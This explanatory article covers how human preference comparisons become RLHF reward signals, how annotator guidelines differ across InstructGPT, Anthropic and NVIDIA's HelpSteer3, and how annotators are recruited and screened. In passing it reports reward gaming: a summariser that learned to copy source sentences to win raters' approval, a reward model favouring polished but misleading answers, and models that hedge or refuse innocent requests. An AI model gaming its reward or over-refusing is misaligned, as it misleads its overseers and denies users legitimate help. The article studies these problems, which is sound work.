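# Instructions and training for people who compare language-model responses

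## How comparisons of responses become a reward signal

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. These judgements come from annotators, whom papers also call labelers, raters or crowdworkers. Annotators follow written guidelines on what to judge, how to weigh one quality against another and what to do in hard cases. Some guidelines are long documents that cover many priorities and corner cases, while others only name a criterion, such as "more helpful", and leave annotators to interpret it.

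Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and tends to reproduce whatever the collection contains, including harmful text. RLHF then pushes it towards responses that people prefer. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to the broad mix of requests that customers sent to the AI company OpenAI. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

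RLHF is no longer the only source of reward in this kind of training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside automatic checks, which work for mathematics and code, and rubrics, which a language model uses to score a response against explicit criteria. Human comparisons remain useful where there is no answer to check, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer.

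### One prompt, four responses, six pairs

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One response (A) explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Another (B) attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose the model also produces C, a correct explanation that takes a whole paragraph, and D, one fluent sentence saying that the sky reflects the sea.

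An annotator now ranks the four responses. A comes first on almost any standard, but the order of the others depends on what the annotator takes "better" to mean. An annotator who puts truth first might choose A, C, B, D, while one who cares most about the request for one sentence might choose A, B, D, C.

Software splits each ranking of four responses into six pairwise comparisons. The two annotators agree on four of them but disagree on whether C beats B and whether C beats D, so the training data will contain contradictory labels for those two pairs. A written rule about length and accuracy could have settled both disagreements.

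To collect comparisons quickly for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, which are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the result.

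A comparison judges a response only against the others the annotator saw. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct. If the model had produced only B and D, the annotator would still have chosen one of them.

### Fitting the reward model

The next step is to train a reward model, which predicts the response that annotators would choose. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. Nobody tells the reward model what number a response deserves. It has only the pairs, and the link between pairs and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

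$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the model behind the formula, each option has a hidden value, and the person perceives that value with some random error and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

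To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,c) - r(x,d)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model gives the chosen response an 80% chance of winning, the loss on that pair is 0.22. If it gives the chosen response only 20%, the loss is 1.61. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring the average down, which widens the gap where annotators were consistent and narrows it where they were not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

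The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by setting the average reward of responses written by their annotators to 0.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising this loss brings the model's choice probabilities as close as possible to those in the dataset, whatever process produced them. If no set of rewards can reproduce the data, the result is the nearest approximation. Real choices break the formula's assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are never circular, one number per response is enough, and it doesn't matter who judged. The last assumption matters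 most for anyone writing guidelines or hiring annotators, because the standard loss does not include the annotator's identity.

### Training the assistant

The reward model then takes over from the annotators. The assistant writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm changes the assistant so that responses with high scores become more likely. For InstructGPT this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. In its usual form the quantity to maximise is

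$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average predicted reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the assistant π diverges from π_ref, the model it started as, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Without it, the assistant would learn to produce responses that score well but that people would not prefer.

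Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization. The comparisons matter just as much in this approach.

### Where the guidelines enter

The loss is calculated from two responses and an annotator's choice between them. Neither the guidelines nor the reason for the choice appears in these formulas. If one annotator rejects D, the sentence about the sea, because a rule puts truth above everything else, and another rejects it because the phrasing is irritating, they produce identical training examples.

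Many interfaces let annotators mark one response as slightly or much better, on scales of five or eight points, but Lambert reports that the common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta made an exception for Llama 2, adding a term to the loss that required a larger gap in reward between responses that annotators had marked as further apart. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains from it.

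Guidelines can therefore influence training only through the labels, the prompts and the choice of annotators. InstructGPT's guidelines told annotators how to judge responses, and the researchers suspected that one instruction, to reward epistemic humility, helped to make the assistant hedge too much. The researchers also had annotators write the first InstructGPT prompts, and later asked annotators to skip any request whose purpose was very unclear, so that instruction affected which requests produced data. A developer who hires annotators because they agree with a set of rules builds those rules into the labels even before they read the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their models to the preferences of a particular group, and that those preferences were shaped by the group's instructions, by the setting of a paid job and by who was giving the instructions.

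### Measuring agreement

Because a reward model learns what people prefer only from the labels, developers want to know how consistent the labels are. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. For the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data, it was 72.6%.

That figure needs a baseline, because two people who toss coins will also agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

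$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. With 72% observed and 50% expected, kappa is 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44. The annotators have covered 44% of the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when studies use different tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early RLHF project in which researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 72.6% for InstructGPT's annotators. But the researchers were picking the best of four responses, where chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is nearly the same for both groups, at 0.47 for the researchers and 0.45 for InstructGPT's annotators. Raw agreement can also overstate reliability when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each mark 90% of responses as harmless, they will agree 82% of the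 time by chance, so 86% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

The probability that an annotator picks one response over another determines both the expected agreement rate and the reward gap. Suppose each annotator independently picks A over B with probability 0.8. Two annotators agree when both pick A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both pick B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. The reward gap that fits these choices is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Even a clear four-to-one preference therefore produces only 68% agreement.

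Inferring preferences from an agreement rate is harder. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would arise if every pair split annotators about 84 to 16, or if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and guessed on the rest. A perfect reward model could predict an individual annotator's choice 84% of the time in the first case, but only 73% in the second. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by others. That is well below the ceiling in the first case and close to it in the second. Determining which case is closer to the truth would require many labels per pair.

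The same split can also have different causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a response chosen 75% of the time may reflect a weak preference. But annotators may instead have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it, or they may understand the criterion differently. For example, "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If three-quarters of annotators consistently apply the first reading and a quarter consistently apply the second, the data show the same 75% as when every annotator chooses that response 75% of the time. The fitted gap is ln 3, about 1.10, in both cases. Clearer guidelines would help if annotators read the criterion differently, but would do little if each annotator wavers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise data cannot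 reveal which hidden types of annotator produced them, and that identifying those types requires rankings of three or more responses.

### What the developer has to decide

Before collecting comparisons, a developer has to decide whom to hire, what to ask them, how much of the question to define, how to check the work and what to do when annotators disagree. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that these decisions depend on what purpose the annotators serve, which technical reports often leave unstated.

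If annotators stand in for the developer, the developer should hire people likely to reproduce its own judgements, define as much as possible, and check their work against labels made by its own researchers. If they supply evidence about facts, expertise matters more, and agreement between them is a reasonable sign of quality. If they speak for the public, the developer needs a representative sample and should not aim for high agreement, since members of the public disagree with each other. The wording of the question also depends on the role. Asking which response best fits company policy calls for a different judgement from asking what most people would find offensive.

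Money limits all of these choices. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, and says much of the early data is likely to be discarded while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons. Labeling every pair twice would have halved the number of pairs they could afford, but a pair with one label can't show whether labelers disagree. Outsiders can rarely inspect how companies make these trade-offs now. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

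When several people judge the same item, the developer can take the majority's verdict, train on the percentage of votes for each option, give some groups more weight, or remove annotators who seem unreliable. The choice can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators in an analysis of existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

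## What annotators are told: minimal and detailed instructions

Developers differ widely in how much they define the criteria for annotators. One published set of instructions is about 250 words long and leaves the meaning of "helpful" to the annotator. Another contains five rating scales, twelve checkboxes, a list of prompts to skip and an order of priority for close calls.

### Leaving "helpful" to the annotator

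The short set comes from *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023). Annotators read a prompt and two responses from a chatbot, then marked on a slider from 1 to 8 which response was more helpful. Lambert defined the more helpful response as the one the annotator "personally" found more useful, and suggested they consider which response they would prefer to get back. Annotators unfamiliar with the topic could do some light research or skip the task.

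Lambert based the text partly on InstructGPT's guidelines, but left out their definitions of truth and harm and their rules for weighing one quality against another. What remains is a warning about responses that promise to do what the user asked and then stop, that turn into an invented conversation between a human and an AI, or that break off mid-word.

Annotators can hardly misapply this definition, because they know best what they find useful. But it gives them no reason to question a first impression. An annotator who likes the fluent sentence about the sky reflecting the sea and doesn't look it up has still followed the instructions.

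The AI company Anthropic had taken a similar approach on a much larger scale a year earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explained that their goal was to test training techniques, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they let annotators interpret the words largely as they saw fit. Annotators chatted with a model about any task that could be done in text, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons from the two kinds of conversation.

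Bai and colleagues relied on annotators' intuition partly because they expected human feedback to have the greatest advantage over other methods where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For example, most people can tell a tactful reply from a clumsy one, but few could write a rule that separates them. The researchers also expected diverse data to be very valuable, and hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

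Anthropic's annotators needed less guidance because they wrote the requests themselves and knew what they wanted. Annotators for InstructGPT mostly judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers and had to guess what each customer meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these guesses could be wrong.

Anthropic favoured minimal instructions in principle but gave annotators more detail in practice. Annotators first saw a short pop-up, which for ordinary conversations linked to a longer page with worked examples. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic marked down a reply that asked for a description of the pets, because the assistant did not need one to begin helping. It also criticised a reply that cited a made-up statistic and another in which the assistant claimed to have a son who was good with animals. The best reply gave correct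 advice and suggested seeing a professional if serious problems arose.

On the longer page, Anthropic also asked annotators to check specific factual claims and to be very careful not to reward falsehoods. Its staff discussed hard cases every day on Slack with about 30 regular annotators, and sent them a list of advanced suggestions, one of which was to treat confident inaccuracy as a kind of harm. So Anthropic took a firm position on honesty, although it left the meaning of "helpful" mostly open. The warnings had a limited effect. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and found that annotators often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

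### Writing the trade-offs down

OpenAI gave annotators much more detailed definitions for InstructGPT. The instructions for the final evaluation of the models define a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. Such a response answers the question the user meant to ask, does not ramble and does not assume that "football" means American football. It also does not invent context, for example by claiming in a polite email reply that the user is free next weekend.

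A truthful response contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary, for instance, should use only what is in the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise, because answering that the reason is "not totally clear" would mislead.

OpenAI defines a harmless response as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment, or institutions or resources that human wellbeing depends on. Bad real-world advice counts as harmful. Sexual or violent content counts only if the user did not ask for it.

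Most of the remaining text concerns conflicts between these qualities. By default, annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They made an exception only when three conditions held together:

- one response was much more helpful than the other;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

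Ouyang and colleagues told annotators that if two responses were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, they should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people whom the task would affect. If they could not tell which one that was, they were to mark a tie. In borderline cases, they were to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Beyond that, they were to use their best judgement.

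Before ranking the responses, annotators gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it. Some questions were about whether the response attempted the wrong task, satisfied constraints such as a length limit, or made up facts. Others were about sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected class, and encouragement of violence or self-harm. Annotators also recorded whether the response expressed an opinion, made a moral judgement, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

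Annotators originally marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this label during the project because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Toxic text could do harm in a public chatbot but be valuable to a developer who needs examples to train a toxicity filter. Many of the prompts came from people experimenting with OpenAI's models on a test page, so annotators had few clues about how the text would eventually be used. The researchers replaced the label with narrower questions, mostly about what an annotator can see in the text.

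Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling data for the reward model. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They did not use that order in training because they would have had to decide when the assistant should refuse a request. Different applications carry different risks, so they wanted developers to be able to adjust refusals for each product, and they worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests.

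InstructGPT's guidelines are the best-known public example of instructions for annotators. The project's public repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), links to two documents, one for the final evaluation and one for labeling toxic text. Neither is the version used for the training labels, so anyone who uses them as a template is not working from the text that shaped InstructGPT's reward model.

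OpenAI's researchers also rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. All 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions were clear, but about 40 had worked on the project, and people can find a rule clear and still apply it differently. The toxicity instructions still contained errors. They open by describing a scale from 0 to 2 for how plausibly a response continues a text, but the scale itself runs from 1 to 7, and a later example treats a score of 2 as good.

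### Detailed guidelines in a 2025 dataset

The most detailed of the four sets of instructions accompanies *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 language models. The prompts cover general requests, science and mathematics, programming, and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked for two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently.

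Annotators first checked whether they should judge the prompt. They skipped prompts that contained personal information, depended on events after July 2024 or needed abilities that the models lacked, such as internet access. They also skipped requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose, so even a novelist's question about how a character might build a bomb would go unrated. Because of these exclusions, annotators rarely faced the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that InstructGPT's guidelines discuss at length. A reward model trained only on this dataset therefore has almost no dangerous requests to learn from.

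For the remaining prompts, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two responses on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | Response 1 is much better |
| −2 | Response 1 is better |
| −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| 1 | Response 2 is slightly better |
| 2 | Response 2 is better |
| 3 | Response 2 is much better |
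| −100 | Neither response is valid |

Annotators should judge responses first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then on clarity. Length and complexity should normally count only when everything else is equal. Annotators should consider how serious the mistakes are, not just how many there are. For example, if the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that wrongly names England but gets the date and city right.

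Annotators also justified each preference in 10 to 50 words, beginning with a set phrase that stated which response was better and by how much. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not ChatGPT or any other language model. Wang and colleagues used the justifications to study why annotators chose the responses they did. About half contained words related to correctness, and about half contained words related to clarity.

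In the programming part, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments. Words about length or detail appeared in 38% of the programming justifications, compared with 31% for general prompts. The researchers think the extra instruction probably explains the difference. But the programming responses were also about a fifth longer, which could have drawn attention to length without any instruction.

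The researchers then filtered the judgements. If even one annotator marked both responses as invalid, they removed the pair. Otherwise they kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, and rounded the average to a whole number. The rule works out as follows for three invented sets of scores:

| Annotators' scores | Scores kept | Result |
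|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, −1, −3 | 2, 2, 1 | Average 1.67, recorded as 2: Response 2 is better |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | Average 0.33, recorded as 0: a tie, not used to train the reward model |
| 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 | Gap of 4 points: pair discarded |

In the first row, two of the five annotators preferred Response 1, one of them strongly, but the final label does not reflect this. Wang and colleagues argue that a large disagreement suggests the task was too subjective or annotators missed something important. Removing a judgement improves the data if the annotator missed an error, but hides a real division if people want different things. Filtering also affects measured agreement. The dataset has a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones. The researchers attribute this partly to their strict recruitment and quality control, and partly to the removal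 of outliers and disputed pairs.

The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model identifies the better response. Both scores were about ten points higher than the best reward models had achieved before.

### One pair of responses, two verdicts

Suppose a user asks for an eight-week plan to prepare for a 10-kilometre run. Response A gives a sensible schedule for every week, but cites a nonexistent university study in which 83% of runners who followed the plan avoided injury. Response B gives accurate advice to build up distance slowly, rest between runs and buy good shoes, but doesn't include a plan.

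Under InstructGPT's evaluation rules, an annotator would favour B by default because it is more truthful, then check whether the exception applies. A is much more helpful, and one false sentence in a sound schedule arguably makes A only slightly less truthful. Running is not an obviously high-stakes domain, so the annotator would choose A.

An annotator for Anthropic would have asked for the plan themselves and might choose A for the same reason. But the longer instructions include a specific warning about made-up statistics, and an annotator who heeded it and looked for the study would probably choose B. Anthropic gave no rule for weighing a useful schedule against an invented study, so two careful annotators could choose differently.

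Suppose the user also mentions taking medication for high blood pressure. The responses stay the same, but the user now seems to be asking for medical advice. The exception in InstructGPT's evaluation rules no longer applies, so B wins. Under the order of priorities OpenAI used for its training labels, A would probably still win. A HelpSteer3-Preference annotator might have to skip the prompt.

Annotators can also disagree when they apply InstructGPT's rules. One who thinks that inventing a study is a serious deception would not accept that A is only "slightly" less truthful, and would choose B even for the healthy runner. But the two annotators can now identify the word they disagree about, and the developer can add an example that settles it.

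### The arguments for each approach

The best practical argument for detailed guidelines is that they make it possible to find and correct problems. Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers, advises its customers in *Writing great instructions* to expect many unforeseen cases early in a project. It recommends recording each clarification in a shared spreadsheet and numbering each version of the guidelines. If clarifications exist only in a Slack channel, new annotators struggle to catch up. Version numbers also help with model training, because a developer who changes a rule halfway through a project needs to know which labels came before the change.

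Wang and colleagues rate the quality of Anthropic's 2022 data as poor. They consider NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset better, partly because its annotators had fuller guidelines and more examples. But NVIDIA also trained its annotators, admitted only those who passed preliminary assignments, and reviewed labels by hand. The two datasets also contain responses from different models, so the comparison cannot show how much the guidelines contributed.

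The drawback of detailed guidelines is that a mistaken or arbitrary rule affects every label in the same direction. When annotators follow their own habits, one person's fondness for long responses may offset another's fondness for short ones. Ties are an example. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark ties and dropped them from the training data. Anthropic's annotators chose a button near the middle, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences. Lambert's annotators had to lean one way or the other but could choose which. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators who considered two responses tied had to slightly prefer the shorter one. If three annotators see a tie and all follow the rule, the pair enters the training data as a preference for brevity that comes from NVIDIA's rule and that none of them may have felt. NVIDIA may have wanted this, since human preference data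 often rewards excessive length.

Minimal instructions avoid this problem, and they can capture judgements the developer did not think to write down. Anthropic's results offer some support. Its researchers had earlier written pairs of responses to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with an intended winner in each pair. A reward model trained on the annotators' intuitive choices picked the intended winner 86% of the time. Its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

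Strict checking that rewarded agreement might also have pushed Anthropic's annotators towards easy subjects. When Bai and colleagues had annotators review one another's conversations, people who discussed difficult topics often received lower agreement scores, because choosing between sophisticated replies is harder.

The wisdom-of-the-crowd argument is weaker. Crowds outperform individuals when many people judge independently and their errors cancel out. At one point in Anthropic's project, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the regular annotators shared a Slack channel where staff discussed hard cases. Each choice normally came from one person in the middle of a conversation, so there were no other judgments of the same pair to offset a mistake.

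When instructions are minimal, annotators' judgments depend heavily on what they already know. Someone who has asked for help with a cover letter can usually tell without instructions which draft is more useful. The same person may not notice an invented statistic, and cannot know without being told how a company wants to balance the risk of bad medical advice against the annoyance of a refusal.

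### What is public about current guidelines

Little is public about the instructions that leading AI companies give annotators today. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and the public example of instructions he gives is still InstructGPT's, from 2022.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including which instructions take precedence when they conflict. OpenAI notes that the public version may omit some details. The document is not an annotation manual and does not describe how annotators apply its principles when choosing between two responses.

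Some vendors publish sample instructions. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, annotators write their own prompts, rank the responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain the ranking. The definitions resemble those OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but the order is closer to the one OpenAI used for its training labels than to the one in its published evaluation instructions. The sample does not show which instructions any particular customer uses.

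Most other information comes from leaks. In 2023 Bloomberg obtained guidelines for people who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some tasks required raters to judge answers using what they already knew or a quick web search, with no need for a "rigorous fact check". One example in the training documents concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug, whereas NVIDIA's annotators would have skipped a request for medical advice.

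Several larger leaks followed in 2025. Business Insider found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the documents included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, with guidance on specific weaknesses of Bard. Inc. magazine then found safety guidelines from Surge AI, another vendor, on subjects including medical advice, hate speech and violence. Futurism reports that these guidelines were last updated in July 2024. Blum (2025), who wrote the Inc. article, quotes a rule under which annotators should treat claims about AI taking over the world as not dangerous and mark them "Unrelated to Safety".

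In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's standards for acceptable chatbot behaviour, which applied to staff and contractors. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, condemned some of the contents but considered such documents among the best available descriptions of how AI systems should behave, and called for companies to be more open about them.

A leaked document may reflect a vendor's choices rather than the AI company's. Business Insider obtained a Surge AI spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's models (*Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI models*). Anthropic responded that the vendor had created the list without its involvement. Vendors may also influence labels through how they train annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators usually judged one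 response clearly better, while Translated's gave more cautious verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI encouraged stronger judgements, though Translated's annotators may also have had easier prompts.

Business Insider (2026) reviewed dozens of pages of instructions for a different kind of work. About 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers from various industries, employed through the company Handshake AI for an OpenAI project, had to invent a persona and create tasks that reflected real work in their occupation.

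## Selecting, training and calibrating annotators

Guidelines work only if annotators apply them as the developer intended. In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Annotators liked the summaries much more than the researchers did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes this mismatch, which led OpenAI to supervise annotators much more closely.

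Annotators working for Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. Under their instructions, which were only a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one contained information that was not in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves.

After training on 60,000 of these choices for each kind of text, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons.

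The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is rarely false. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found 26 and 29 accurate. For another model, trained to imitate human-written summaries, 8 and 19 were accurate. Copying was therefore an easy way for the model to satisfy the instructions, but that does not explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because this let them work quickly. They did not test this explanation separately.

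The researchers also agreed with annotators on Reddit summaries far less often than they agreed with each other, which pointed to a problem. They chose the same summary as each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their agreement with annotators was 46% according to the main text, but 38% according to a table in the appendix, which gives 46% as the rate between annotators.

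Scale AI checked freelancers' work with hidden test questions. A few trusted annotators labeled a large set of examples, and the company mixed those on which they agreed into the ordinary work. It removed freelancers who did badly on them. But OpenAI was retraining the reward model while the labels came in, so a poor annotator's choices could affect training before anyone noticed. The test questions also used summaries from the original model, so they became recognisable as training changed the new model's style. They mostly tested whether freelancers agreed with Scale AI's trusted annotators, and the company only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own.

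### What OpenAI changed

The following year, many of the same researchers changed how they collected labels for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They sent annotators large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the work. They also personally trained the annotators and stayed in regular contact with them.

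On a subset of comparisons between two summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The 4-point difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that annotators understood the task better than the researchers who designed it.

The 77% applies to summaries from one model. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues put agreement between annotators and researchers at about 73%. It ranged from roughly 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the strongest on the easiest.

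The new model also produced better summaries. After an adjustment for length, annotators preferred them to human-written ones about 65% of the time, and the researchers checked that the model was not simply copying. But the researchers had also used larger models and changed the training method, so better management of annotators cannot account for all of the improvement.

### Recruitment

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Annotators earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so they had less reason to take shortcuts.

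For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small to make it easier to communicate closely with people who did the work full time, but so few people could not represent everyone who would use the models.

Anthropic recruited workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where hourly pay was easy to arrange, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced most of the data. The researchers invited only US workers with Amazon's "master" qualification. Samples from the wider pool had looked considerably worse, although the researchers did not study the difference systematically.

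### Screening tests

InstructGPT's annotators would see whatever OpenAI's customers had typed, including violent, sexual and political text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore looked for people who could recognise sensitive content and handle it well. They used four criteria:

- Candidates flagged prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
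- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average writing score of 6. These were soft cut-offs, and the final choice was subjective. The researchers also wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive content about many different groups. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not select annotators by demographics, so the researchers used the question about cultural groups instead.

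Only the ranking exercise closely resembled the work of comparing responses. The writing exercise was there partly because the same team also wrote example responses for the model to imitate.

Meta's screening was longer. *Llama 2*, the 2023 report on its family of models, describes four tests (*Llama 2* (2023)):

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, lasting 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section, then an average score of 4 on the others |
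| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
| 3 | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average score above 4 |

Annotators who compared responses for Llama 2 probably took these tests, though it is not certain that all of them did. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers have published about their training data, associates the tests with people who wrote example responses. But Meta introduces the tests as a way to choose annotators for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the tests involve ranking. In Meta's later quality review, reviewers corrected grammar, edited text and sent back rejected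 work with feedback, which makes sense only for written responses.

The third test has a high pass mark of 27 out of 31, or 87%. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Someone who matched the reference answers at that rate would pass Meta's test only about once in 20 attempts, so its questions were probably clearer than everyday comparisons. A test like this can identify people who have misunderstood the guidelines, but it gives little information about how they will judge close calls.

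Anthropic selected annotators by the quality of their conversations with the model, not by agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its replies. Writing was also easier to check. They read samples of conversations from the 20 or so most prolific workers, looking for sophistication and variety. They kept working with the people who did well and banned a few others whose data was very poor.

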